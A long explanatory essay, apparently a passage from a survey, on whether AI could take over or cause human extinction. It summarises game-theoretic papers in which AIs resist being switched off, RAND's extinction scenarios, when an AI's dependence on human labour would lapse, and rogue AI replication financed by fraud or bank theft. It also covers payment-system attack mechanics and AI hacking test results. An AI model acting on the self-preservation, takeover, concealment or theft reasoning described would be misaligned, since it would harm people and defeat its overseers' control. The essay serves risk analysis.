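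In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from his 2026 book on AI, Stock doubts that an AI would see any point in getting rid of humans, because people already work late into the night, cheaply and willingly, to build it data centres, power stations and chips. He also thinks AI would be happier in space, which is cold, dry and practically boundless, than on a planet covered in water.

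Stock then imagines how an AI could get rid of people if it wanted to, and this scenario contains the best reply to his argument. The AI waits a century while its willing human servants mass-produce robots to run the factories and train them to do everything humans do, until it no longer needs the servants. An AI that depended on human labour at first would have good reason to keep people alive, but that reason would steadily weaken as people built and trained their replacements.

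### Contracts while both sides can still lose

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) considers an earlier stage, when AIs are roughly as capable as humans and a war would be risky for both. Under present law, an AI is its developer's property. If it shares 40% of the developer's goals and a replacement would share 80%, the developer has a strong reason to switch it off, and the AI has a strong reason to resist. The paper models this as a game in which each side chooses to attack the other or ignore it. For humans, attacking includes switching the AI off or retraining it.

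| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans ignore the AI | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

Salib and Goldstein don't think humans could avoid conflict with AIs just by promising not to switch them off. Humans would lose a lot by keeping the promise, so the AIs would doubt it. If the AIs were growing stronger, humans would also be tempted to strike while they could still win. Threatening to punish the AIs would achieve little, because an AI that already expects to be deleted has hardly anything left to lose.

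"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be unenforceable, since nobody would be left to sue. But courts could enforce billions of small bargains, such as computing power in exchange for a cancer cure, and whichever side attacked would lose all future bargains. Property would also give AIs something to lose, so fines could deter them.

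Trade would make peace a stable outcome, provided that each side expects the other to keep the peace. Suppose, with invented figures, that trade is worth 250 a period to each side and that δ is 0.9. All future trade is then worth 2,500, which raises the value of peace to 5,500 and makes it better than a successful surprise attack. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing.

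If trade became worth less than 200 a period as the AIs improved, a surprise attack would again be the better choice, and a side that expected this might attack early. Salib and Goldstein think comparative advantage could keep human labour valuable for longer than many people expect. They limit their proposal to AIs that couldn't reliably overpower humanity, and accept that stronger ones might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. Legal rights might therefore help humans and AIs get through a dangerous period when they are almost equally powerful, but they are a poor defence against a superintelligence that no longer needs human work.

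### What happened to earlier rivals

Another hopeful argument is that, historically, species and groups with conflicting goals have rarely wiped each other out. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander among their young, probably because the wolves keep other predators away and the monkeys help the wolves find rodents. Criminal gangs divide up territory more often than they fight to the death. Humans avoid jellyfish and ignore plankton. A more capable AI would find it easier to kill people, but also easier to cooperate with or avoid them, so on this view greater ability is no reason to expect a worse result.

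The examples are real, but counting them this way is misleading. Most species humans ignore don't live on land humans want, and those that do, such as many rainforest animals, have often fared badly. Counting only surviving species also leaves out those humans have already wiped out.

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collects estimates of the share of species that died out because a much more capable one arrived. The cases include large animals that disappeared soon after humans reached them and island birds wiped out by introduced mammals. The estimates run from zero to 67%, with a weighted average of about 7%. He also looks at other comparisons, such as asteroids, earlier inventions and defective products. Depending on how he combines the comparisons, his starting estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from one in 10,000 to one in six.

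Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough, and it depends on many judgements about what counts as a similar case. It is still a fairly good answer to the argument from history, because the same kind of evidence can support a substantial risk. His figures are much higher for loss of control than for extinction. His starting estimates for the share of humanity's present resources that AI would control run from 5% to 60%, and the averages he gets for that share are 16% to 26%, compared with 0.03% to 4% for extinction. The extinction figure rises as he gives more weight to what humans did to other animals.

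## Whether an AI could kill every human and keep running afterwards

An AI that wanted everyone dead, or didn't mind killing them, would need a way to reach every person. It would also need to keep running without the people who maintain its power plants and make its chips. The best-known study of whether an AI could do this is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, May 2025), from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

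### What RAND tested

Vermeer and his two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. One convincing scenario would refute this hypothesis, and they looked for one involving nuclear war, pathogens or deliberate climate change.

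Vermeer and colleagues found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Vermeer expects that some people would survive even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

The result for pathogens was less reassuring. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that RAND could not determine whether a pandemic is a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. The main obstacle to extinction is that some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would have to find and kill them separately.

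Ordinary global warming would leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and the team concluded that making them on a massive scale could leave the whole planet uninhabitable. They called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though they found it unclear what AI would contribute. The study therefore cast more doubt on RAND's hypothesis than the sceptical tone of Vermeer's magazine article suggests.

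In all three scenarios, the team decided, an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to avoid detection for long enough;
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers.

Vermeer thinks an AI that lacked any one of these would fail. He also thinks developers could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

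The study concludes that extinction isn't plausible unless somebody is trying to cause it, but this applies only to the three scenarios it examined. RAND didn't examine the case of an AI whose factories heat the Earth as a by-product, which could cause extinction without anyone intending it.

### Killing nearly everyone

Vermeer points out that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. For a population of eight billion, the arithmetic looks like this:

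| Share of people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |
| 99.99999% | 800 |

The outcome in each row is harder to bring about than the one above it, because the people still alive are those who were hardest for the disaster to reach. They may live on remote islands or have isolated themselves at the first news of it. Some would also adapt by moving or changing what they eat.

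Dispersal helps humans survive because an attacker has to succeed everywhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 isolated communities survive the first disaster, and that the AI has an independent 95% chance of finding and killing everyone in each one in a follow-up search. The chance that it kills everyone in all 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

Even if enough people survived to sustain the species, humanity might still die out. Eight thousand people scattered in groups of twenty, for example, might never meet. RAND's team also thought extinction could remain a high risk even with a viable population, because the survivors would be much more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. The academic review *Extinction of the human species* notes that past natural cataclysms might have wiped humans out if they had happened today. A capable attacker could also combine several methods, as the RAND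 study accepts, so no single method would need to reach everyone.

### An AI with no deadline

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, answered RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. Its main objection is that conquerors seldom win by killing all their subjects. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the population. The Observatory argues that once an AI had taken control in a similar way, it could cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan". A commenter under the post adds that the AI would have billions of years to do it.

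Rotterdam shows that conquest can require far fewer deaths than extermination. It doesn't show that an AI could conquer people this way, because Germany had an army in the country to enforce the surrender. An AI without robots or obedient soldiers would have to get people to enforce it. The Observatory suggests that the AI could manipulate them through the media or hire them with stolen money, but admits that this is speculative.

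But if an AI did gain full control, several of RAND's assumptions would no longer hold. The AI would probably already control the physical systems it needed, having used them to win. RAND's team also thought nobody could cause extreme warming unintentionally, partly because the manufacturer would have to hide the work from human observers. An AI in full control wouldn't have to hide anything, since nobody could stop it.

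Dispersal would also protect people much less, because the AI could search again for the 100 communities in the example above. After a second search with the same odds, the chance that it has killed all of them rises from 0.6% to 78%, and after a third to about 99%. These figures assume that survivors don't get better at hiding, but an AI that could keep searching for centuries wouldn't need to find everyone in its first search.

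A commenter objects that the Observatory unfairly faults RAND's study for leaving out takeover, since RAND deliberately limited the study to methods of extinction. That is a fair defence of the study, but not of citing it as evidence that AI won't cause extinction. For that purpose, the chance of a takeover matters as much as the methods available to an AI that hasn't taken over.

An AI with full control would still have to meet the first and last of RAND's requirements. It would need goals that led it to kill everyone, and it would need to be able to do the work of the people who maintained it before it killed the last of them.

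### Power stations, chip factories and the people in them

An essay on the AI Impacts blog argues that an AI that killed everyone in today's world would probably doom itself. It responds to Yudkowsky's picture of a conflict with a powerful AI, in which everyone on Earth falls over dead in the same second. Data centres depend on people to run the power stations and make replacements for broken parts. The specialised chips that run AI last about five to seven years, and the supply chain for new ones is among the most complicated ever created, with only a few key companies at each step. Much of the knowledge is in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job.

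RAND's team expected the same in a pandemic. Once enough people had died, the infrastructure that AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

According to the essay, a superintelligence might learn to do all this itself, but it couldn't be confident of succeeding without practice, and people would notice an AI running its own chip factory much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. It could also force or persuade the experts to keep working, but it would need the cooperation of a great many people in different parts of the world.

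A reader objected, correctly, that the essay doesn't try to solve these problems from the AI's side and so misses obvious partial remedies. An AI could stockpile chips and spare parts, and it would have to generate much less electricity than people do now because nobody else would be using any. If chips wear out mainly through use, running a tenth of them at a time would make a five-year supply last fifty years. But the extra time would help only an AI with robots good enough to rebuild the industry before its stock ran out.

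In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, proposed the term "self-sufficient" for an AI population that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Current systems clearly can't do this. With hardware like today's, an AI population would need robots to repair power lines and buildings, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power plants. It would also have to cope with pollution from its own industry and with rare disasters such as solar storms.

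An AI that isn't self-sufficient might need far fewer people than are now alive. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* gives two estimates. Cotra suggests that a few thousand might eventually be enough, working alongside millions of robots and following instructions through earpieces. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, thinks it would take tens of millions, because someone has to be at the particular mine in Chile when the robot there gets stuck, and there are jobs like that all over the world.

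Even if an AI needed 50 million people to keep it running, they would be only about 0.6% of humanity. Those people would need farmers and doctors, which would raise the number. But dependence on human labour protects against extinction much better than against mass death, because an AI could keep the people it needed and still let most of humanity die.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) proves that if an AI can get what it needs from any of several identical groups of people, the groups undercut each other, and each ends up with only what it would have had without a deal. People who work in the world's few advanced chip factories would be harder to replace than most, so they might be in a strong bargaining position if they acted together.

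### Robots in 2026

Humanoid robots are the most watched route to a supply chain without people, and manufacturers are making many more of them. Xinhua's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026) reports an estimate of about 13,000 shipped worldwide in 2025. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives about 19,100 for the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier. Yu's *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (2026) gives more than 22,000 for the same period.

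The head of a Chinese industry body claimed that China alone shipped more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of the year (廖, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*). Both he and the research firm behind WAM's figures put China's share at about 97%, so their totals probably differ because they define a humanoid or a shipment differently.

The same research firm says industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments, up from about 50% a year earlier. These shipments don't necessarily mean that robots are replacing many workers, because some of the factory lines are trials, and An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* reports that relatively few humanoids are doing economically valuable work.

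The firm expects shipments of about 60,000 robots in 2026 and half a million by 2030, or growth of 70% a year. Lee thinks replacing human labour might take 100 million to a billion robots. The total ever built would pass 100 million in 2039 if growth continued at 70%, or in 2036 if output doubled every year. Many of the early robots would have worn out by then, so it would take longer to have 100 million working robots. Production could still plausibly reach that scale within two decades, but it is more doubtful whether the robots could do the work.

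Lee doubts it for several reasons. Robots can dance, but picking something up without crushing it is much harder, and no robot has a hand as sensitive as a human's. A human body can work for decades, but a robot isn't worth having if it needs a new elbow motor every week. In most factories, a simpler machine does 90% of the job more cheaply, and a person does the rest. Lee also saw small delivery robots six years ago that worked well and seemed about to be everywhere, but they still haven't spread that widely.

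He sees factory know-how as another obstacle. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, he says, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production.

Cotra thinks the main problem with today's humanoid robots is their software. If so, better AI could make existing robot designs much more useful. She expects companies to train AI on factory know-how because automating that work would be profitable, and she expects later systems to learn unfamiliar jobs quickly by reading and experimenting. She also thinks a superintelligence might bypass humanoids and develop tiny self-replicating machines, some partly biological.

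| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficient AI within 10 years | More likely than not | Very unlikely |
| Within 20 years | No figure | Less than 10% |
| Median forecast | Within 10 years | 50 years |
| Never | No figure | 10–20% |

The disagreement is about what the robots can do, so shipment figures don't settle it. Lee's examples are good evidence that robots spread slowly when people have to do the engineering, but weaker evidence about a world with a superintelligence, which could do much of the engineering itself.

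### When the restraint would lapse

An AI that depends on people has a reason not to kill all of them yet. Mohseni's model makes it possible to work out how long an AI with no concern for people would go on supporting them. Let θ be its independence, meaning the share of its full output that it could produce with all the resources and no human help. Let x be the share of resources needed to sustain the human workers, institutions and infrastructure it relies on. If the AI supports them, it keeps 1 − x and uses it at full productivity. Supporting them therefore pays only while

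1 − x > θ

If people need 5% of resources, the AI gains by cutting them off once it can produce more than 95% as much without their help as with it.

For an AI that plans decades ahead, though, θ might stay close to zero for a long time and then jump, because a single job that only people can do could eventually stop everything else. Once machines learned that job, the AI would no longer depend on people. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure how replaceable the remaining human workers are. The AI might be unsure too, which would give it a reason to wait.

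Mohseni names two developments that would end AI's dependence on humans: AI that can do all the work humans do, and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing without people. Neither is certain, since new jobs for humans might keep appearing. Once the dependence ended, people's only leverage would be the damage they could threaten to do, which would matter less to the AI as its output grew. Something similar has happened in biology. Nearly all complex cells depend on mitochondria, but one single-celled organism lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do their essential work.

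Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that AIs plan anything. In their model, AI systems spread or die out depending on how fast they reproduce, and people help to restore them after failures. If AIs can't restore themselves, a shrinking human population leaves them more exposed to failures. Their numbers then fall, so they do less harm and can't drive the human population to zero. If AIs can grow without people, that protection disappears. The result applies to gradual decline, since in a sudden attack everyone could be dead before the AIs began to fail.

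The restraint also works only on an AI that cares what happens later and judges its own abilities correctly. AI Impacts points out that an AI without long-term goals wouldn't mind dooming itself, though it would also have less reason to seize power. A more worrying case is an AI that expects its developers to replace it. If an attack would be equally likely to succeed now or later, the AI does better by acting now when its chance of surviving after killing everyone is greater than its chance of still existing, with the same goals, once robots can maintain it. The first chance is close to zero today, but the second may also be small because companies replace their models often, unless the AI expects its successors to share its goals.

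AIs' dependence on people does even less to prevent a takeover. Ajeya Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly seize control and keep it while people still did essential physical work, some of it under coercion. The AIs could then use those people to build their robot replacements. In a separate post, she describes a stage well past AI self-sufficiency, when humans would add nothing to any physical task and every country would rely on a fully automated military. She thinks a takeover would then be trivial. Before that stage, there might be a period when AIs could survive without people but people could still fight back.

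Mohseni recommends monitoring how much of the labour, chips and power that AI needs still depends on humans. This is probably easier than monitoring an AI's intentions, because mines and factories are hard to hide. But companies already have commercial reasons to automate them, and Cotra doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would delay automation in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology worked. An AI that planned to outlive humanity could help these companies, and its plan would look like ordinary investment to outsiders.

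## How an AI could take money from banks, or stop them working

An AI raid on the banking system could mean theft or disruption, which have opposite requirements. A thief needs the banks to keep working, because stolen money is worth something only while other people accept it. Stopping the banks from working destroys that value, including the value of anything already stolen. An AI that wanted to buy things would therefore have a reason to keep the financial system healthy, and one would have a reason to freeze it only if it gained something from the damage itself.

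Extortion falls between theft and sabotage. An attacker can disable one bank and demand a ransom, but needs a working payment network to collect it. An AI might also threaten to shut down payments unless people left it running, much as Stuart Russell imagines AI systems using the internet as a shield. That threat works only until the AI carries it out, because people whose banks have already collapsed have less to lose by fighting the AI.

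### What money would buy

An AI could use money to rent computing power, pay people to do physical work, and buy influence through advertising or lobbying. It would usually need a person or company to act for it, because the law doesn't let an AI open a bank account.

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024) describes a scenario in which AIs copy themselves onto computers that their developers don't control, earn or steal money, and spend it on more computers for more copies. METR found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale, and named email fraud against businesses as one possible source of income. Americans reported losing about $2.9 billion to such fraud in 2023. A twentieth of that, $145 million, would be enough to rent about 8,000 advanced AI chips for a year at $2 an hour each.

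Those chips could run many copies of an AI, but the largest AI data centres have hundreds of thousands of chips. Far more money is also available legally. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), written for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), counts 14 deals since 2023 in which AI firms finance one another. The deals involve about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, or about 6,500 times the proceeds of the imagined fraud.

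An AI that works for its developer can already benefit from money without stealing it. If customers pay for its work, the developer will buy more chips to run it and connect it to more systems, and the AI never has to explain where the money came from or prove who it is. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested AI agents on the separate tasks involved in replicating themselves, and found that they could rent cloud computers but struggled with identity checks. Models have improved a lot since then, so that result is weak evidence of what they can do now.

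Theft could also cost an AI everything if it led people to discover the AI and shut it down. Let K be the money it could actually spend after a theft, V the value of what it expects to achieve if it stays undiscovered, and d the chance that the theft gives it away. If discovery leaves it with nothing, stealing pays only when

(1 − d) × (V + K) > V, or K > V × d/(1 − d)

With a 10% chance of discovery, the theft has to be worth more than a ninth of everything else the AI hopes to achieve, and with a 50% chance, more than all of it. An AI with large, long-term plans would therefore rarely find a bank theft worth the risk, but one that expected its developer to replace it next month would have much less to lose.

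A superintelligence might make d very small. But the same ability would make it extremely good at earning money legally, so it would have less need to steal. Theft makes the most sense for a system that is already outside its developer's control, can't find honest customers and needs money quickly. That description fits a moderately capable system better than a superintelligence.

### How a payment moves, and who can stop it

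Suppose a company in Ohio pays $1 million to a supplier in Texas that uses a different bank. Several institutions must act before the supplier's balance goes up.

| Step | What happens | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The company tells its bank to pay | Its bank, if the order looks forged, exceeds a limit or names someone under sanctions |
| Clearing | The banks exchange the details and work out what each owes the other | Either bank or the clearing house, by rejecting the payment |
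| Settlement | The central bank moves money from one bank's account to the other's | Nobody, once it has happened |
| Credit | The supplier's bank adds the money to the supplier's account | The supplier's bank or a court, by freezing the account |

Banks settle payments with reserves, which they keep in accounts at the central bank. In the United States, most large payments between banks go through Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs. Fedwire settles each payment separately as soon as it receives the sending bank's request, so clearing and settlement happen together. A private system called CHIPS reduces the amount of money banks have to move by offsetting payments. If one bank owes another $100 million and is owed $90 million in return, only $10 million has to move.

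Payments between countries often pass through other banks, because the payer's bank and the recipient's bank may not have accounts at the same central bank. SWIFT, a messaging network, carries the payment orders between banks but doesn't move money.

Settlement is final, meaning the sending bank can't take the money back by itself. It can still ask the receiving bank to return it, and the receiving bank can freeze whatever is left in the account. A thief therefore has to move the money on before anyone notices.

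A thief gains little by changing a number in one bank's database. Another bank will accept the money only if reserves arrive with it, and staff who compare the records will eventually find the difference. Even after a real transfer, the money is in an account under somebody's name, at a bank that has to watch for suspicious payments. The thief has to move it through more accounts, companies or countries to hide its origin, and each transfer gives another institution a chance to stop it. If each of five transfers had an 80% chance of getting through, all five would succeed only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33).

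### The Bangladesh Bank and Bybit thefts

In February 2016, thieves sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 forged SWIFT orders to pay out about $951 million from the account of Bangladesh's central bank. The New York Fed carried out five of them, worth $101 million. A bank along the route queried a $20 million payment to Sri Lanka because somebody had misspelled "foundation", and that money came back. The other $81 million, about 8.5% of what the thieves had asked for, reached accounts in Manila, and most of it disappeared into casinos.

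Luck played a large part in stopping the rest. A Reuters investigation found that the New York Fed had held the remaining orders for review partly because the word "Jupiter", in the address of the Manila bank branch, matched the name of an unrelated company under sanctions. An AI would be unlikely to make a spelling mistake, but it couldn't have known every word that might set off a filter. It would also still have needed help at the Manila branch, whose manager was later convicted of money laundering by a Philippine court.

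Cryptocurrency removes many of these checks. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in the cryptocurrency ether from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, after its staff approved what looked like a routine transfer. The FBI blamed North Korea. No central bank was involved in the transfer, and nobody could reverse it.

The thieves still had to turn the ether into something they could use. A blockchain, the shared ledger that records who owns a cryptocurrency, is public, so investigators could follow the coins from one address to the next. Two months after the theft, Bybit's chief executive said that about 69% of the money was still traceable, 28% could no longer be traced and just under 4% was frozen. Tracing the coins doesn't recover them, but it makes them harder to sell to anyone who checks where they came from.

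An AI would probably find cryptocurrency easier to steal than bank money, since it can hold coins without a bank account and pay anyone who accepts them. Like earlier thieves, it would have difficulty spending a large sum on things sold for ordinary money. The two thefts show that very large sums can be stolen, and that the financial system can lose $1.5 billion without anyone's bank card failing. Bybit itself borrowed money and kept paying its customers. Neither theft helps much in judging whether an AI could steal enough to threaten humanity.

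### What happens when one big bank can't pay

Intruders who get into a bank to steal from it might also be able to disrupt its operations. In 2018, thieves broke into Bancomext in Mexico and Banco de Chile. In *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, published by the New York Fed, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020) note that the thieves stayed hidden for a long time before they acted, and that someone with a different aim could have used that time to learn when an attack would do the most damage. They also estimate how far the disruption would spread if an attack left one large American bank unable to make payments.

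Eisenbach and colleagues used records of Fedwire payments from 2018, when banks sent about $2.8 trillion through the system on an average day. The five most active banks sent nearly half of it. For each day of the year, the researchers took each of these five banks in turn and deleted all the payments it had sent that day, but kept the payments it had received.

A bank that can receive payments but not send them becomes a "liquidity black hole". Other banks keep paying it, because Fedwire can add money to its account even if the bank's computers are down. It sends none of that money out, so the other banks end the day with less than they expected.

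The researchers counted another bank as impaired if its reserves at the end of the day fell below

average reserves − 2 × standard deviation

with both figures taken from the previous 30 days. The standard deviation measures how much the reserves usually vary. A bank that normally ended the day with $10 billion, and had a standard deviation of $1 billion, would count as impaired below $8 billion.

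On average, 6% of the other institutions were impaired. Many of them were very large, so together they held 38% of bank assets, not counting the bank under attack. The journal version, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2022), *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system*, gives 31% of the network. The working paper also tries several variations:

| Variation | Result |
|---|---|
| The attack comes on one of the busiest days in the calendar | The share of bank assets affected is about 11% larger than on an average day |
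| It comes when the target has unusually large payments to make | About 25% larger |
| It comes on the worst day of the year for that target | About 63% larger |
| It disables a supplier that serves several large and medium-sized banks | Banks with 60% of assets are impaired |
| It lasts five days | The average shortfall grows from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion on the fifth |

Missed payments by small banks could also impair the largest ones. Eisenbach and colleagues found that on 9% of days, there was a group of American banks, each with less than $10 billion in assets, whose failure to pay would impair at least one of the largest institutions. The figure rose to 72% when they included American branches of foreign banks of the same size.

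An outsider would struggle to work out which day an attack would do the most damage. Money and Banking's *Cyber risk, financial stability and the payments system* points out that studying weaknesses in a financial network often requires records of individual transactions, which are normally secret. An intruder inside one bank could see that bank's payments, but not the whole network. An AI that had entered many banks at once would see much more of it.

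Banks might also panic and hold back their own payments if they noticed that expected ones weren't arriving. In the study, this hardly increased the number of impaired banks, but the payments not made could total more than 2.5 times America's daily GDP. Companies might miss payrolls or fail to pay suppliers even though their own banks were working.

In the 38% figure, an impaired bank is one with much lower reserves than usual. It isn't bankrupt, may not even be short of money by most people's standards, and could often borrow from the Federal Reserve. The main scenario also assumes that nobody reacts for a whole day. Fewer banks would be impaired if they learned of the attack and stopped paying the attacked bank, or if that bank managed to send some of its payments.

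Other assumptions make the estimate too low. The scenario lasts only one day and leaves out about half of Fedwire's participants, mostly small ones. The estimate also excludes the business that shops and factories would lose, and the effects of a CHIPS failure, which might force banks to send extra payments worth about three times their reserves.

In the worst case, a bank loses its records of who owns what. The Federal Reserve can lend to a bank whose computers are down, but a loan doesn't repair false or missing records. If the missing payments became permanent losses, the shortfall could equal 37% of core capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, at the hardest-hit 5% of impaired banks. The government might have to close the banks while staff rebuilt the records.

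Even a payment freeze that lasted long enough to kill people would not come close to killing everyone, because people could ration goods, extend credit and use cash. An AI that wanted people dead would have little reason to start with banks. Freezing payments makes more sense as a threat, a distraction or one part of a larger attack.

### What AI systems have managed in tests

AISI has built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all the steps, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A few weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete them all.

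This was a big step up, but the network was easier to attack than a bank's because no defenders were watching it and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI said it couldn't tell from the test whether Mythos could break into a well-defended system. An attacker who captured a bank's office computers would still have to reach the systems that make payments, and then get the money past other banks. The result is better evidence that AI can help with disruption than that it can carry out a large theft.

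There is more direct evidence that an AI could steal cryptocurrency. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves money automatically, so a mistake in it can let a stranger take the money. In a project supported by Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues collected 405 contracts that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025. They gave AI agents up to an hour to steal from each contract in a simulated copy of its blockchain, so no real money was at risk.

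Ten models together succeeded against 207 of the contracts and took a simulated $550 million. Some of the models might have learned about the thefts in training, so the researchers looked separately at contracts that thieves had exploited after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together succeeded against 19 of these, just over half, and took up to a simulated $4.6 million. Two of the contracts accounted for 92% of that money.

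Xiao and colleagues also tested Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, worth $3,694 altogether. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, which left a profit of about $109 per flaw. Four days later, a real thief independently found one of the flaws and took about $1,000.

Nobody could finance a takeover that way, but the margin may not stay small. The amount the best models could steal in the simulator had been doubling about every 1.3 months. At that rate, $4.6 million would become about $2.8 billion after another year. Xiao and colleagues expect the growth to level off. It has to, because thieves can't take more than the flawed contracts hold. Developers can also use the same models to find mistakes before thieves do.

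More recent models are much better at this kind of work. In February 2026, OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm published another smart-contract test, EVMbench. GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 72% on its exploitation tasks, compared with about 32% for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. But neither test measures the skills behind the largest thefts. Xiao and colleagues left out cases that depended on deceiving people or on stolen passwords and keys, which would have excluded a theft like Bybit's. Their agents also didn't have to launder the coins, since they succeeded as soon as the coins reached their simulated account.

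### What central banks and regulators did in 2026

Anthropic's Mythos model changed how financial authorities talked about AI. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, asked in a bulletin whether Mythos called for a fundamental rethink of how robust payment and settlement networks are. According to *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026), the Financial Times reported in May that Anthropic had agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board on weaknesses the model had found in the global financial system. The G20 countries set up the board after the 2008 crisis to monitor risks that could spread across borders. Its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, had asked for the briefing.

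The advice that followed was mostly about limiting damage. The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) assumed that some attacks would get through, and recommended controls that stop a breach from spreading, tests of how banks would cope, and plans for restoring essential services quickly. In July, the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches over the EU's financial system, judged that such models had "drastically increased" the risks to individual institutions and to the system as a whole (ESRB, 2026).

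Some of the work concerns AI that banks and traders use themselves. Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* describes the Financial Stability Board's consultation on 12 proposed practices for firms. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reports that the Bank of England was considering ways to cut off AI trading systems in an emergency. The danger here is different from theft or sabotage, because a trading program could damage a market just by trading badly.

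At the end of August, Bailey wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) quotes him as telling firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". This would resemble the case in the New York Fed study where one supplier's failure impairs banks with 60% of assets. The Financial Stability Board (2026) reports that he asked governments to support the safe release of advanced models. Martin notes that the letter followed incidents in which models under test had attacked outside systems without permission. But central banks still worry mostly about criminals and hostile states with better tools.

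The IMF repeated its warning in October. The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks* reports the IMF's estimate that, in over 70% of cases in 2026, software makers had almost no time to fix a flaw before somebody exploited it, up 20 percentage points from a year earlier. The IMF listed cyberattacks, a fall in AI shares and a rise in government borrowing costs as the main dangers to markets. AI could therefore set off a financial crisis without any attack, if investors were disappointed in it and AI shares fell.

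Two days later Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, called AI a "systemic risk" to the global financial system. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns banks to prepare for AI-enabled cyber breaches* (2026) reports that the Bank was working with banks on "bare metal" recovery, in which a completely separate system can take over if the main one fails. A separate system is probably the most useful of the measures, because it helps whether the attacker is a thief, a government or an AI. It would help less against an intruder patient enough to get into it first.

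Actual incidents had been less alarming than the warnings. Income Magazine's *BCE* reports that the European Central Bank found that malicious acts made up a fairly small share of major cyber incidents at eurozone banks between early 2025 and September 2026, and that most of them did little harm. About a third of cyber incidents came from outside suppliers. According to Dagens PS's *Riksbanken varnar för AI-hot mot bankerna*, EU banks reported more than 4,000 serious IT incidents of all kinds over roughly the same period, or about 190 a month. European banks evidently cope with many incidents, but most are accidents that affect one place at a time, whereas an intelligent attacker would try to disrupt many places at once.

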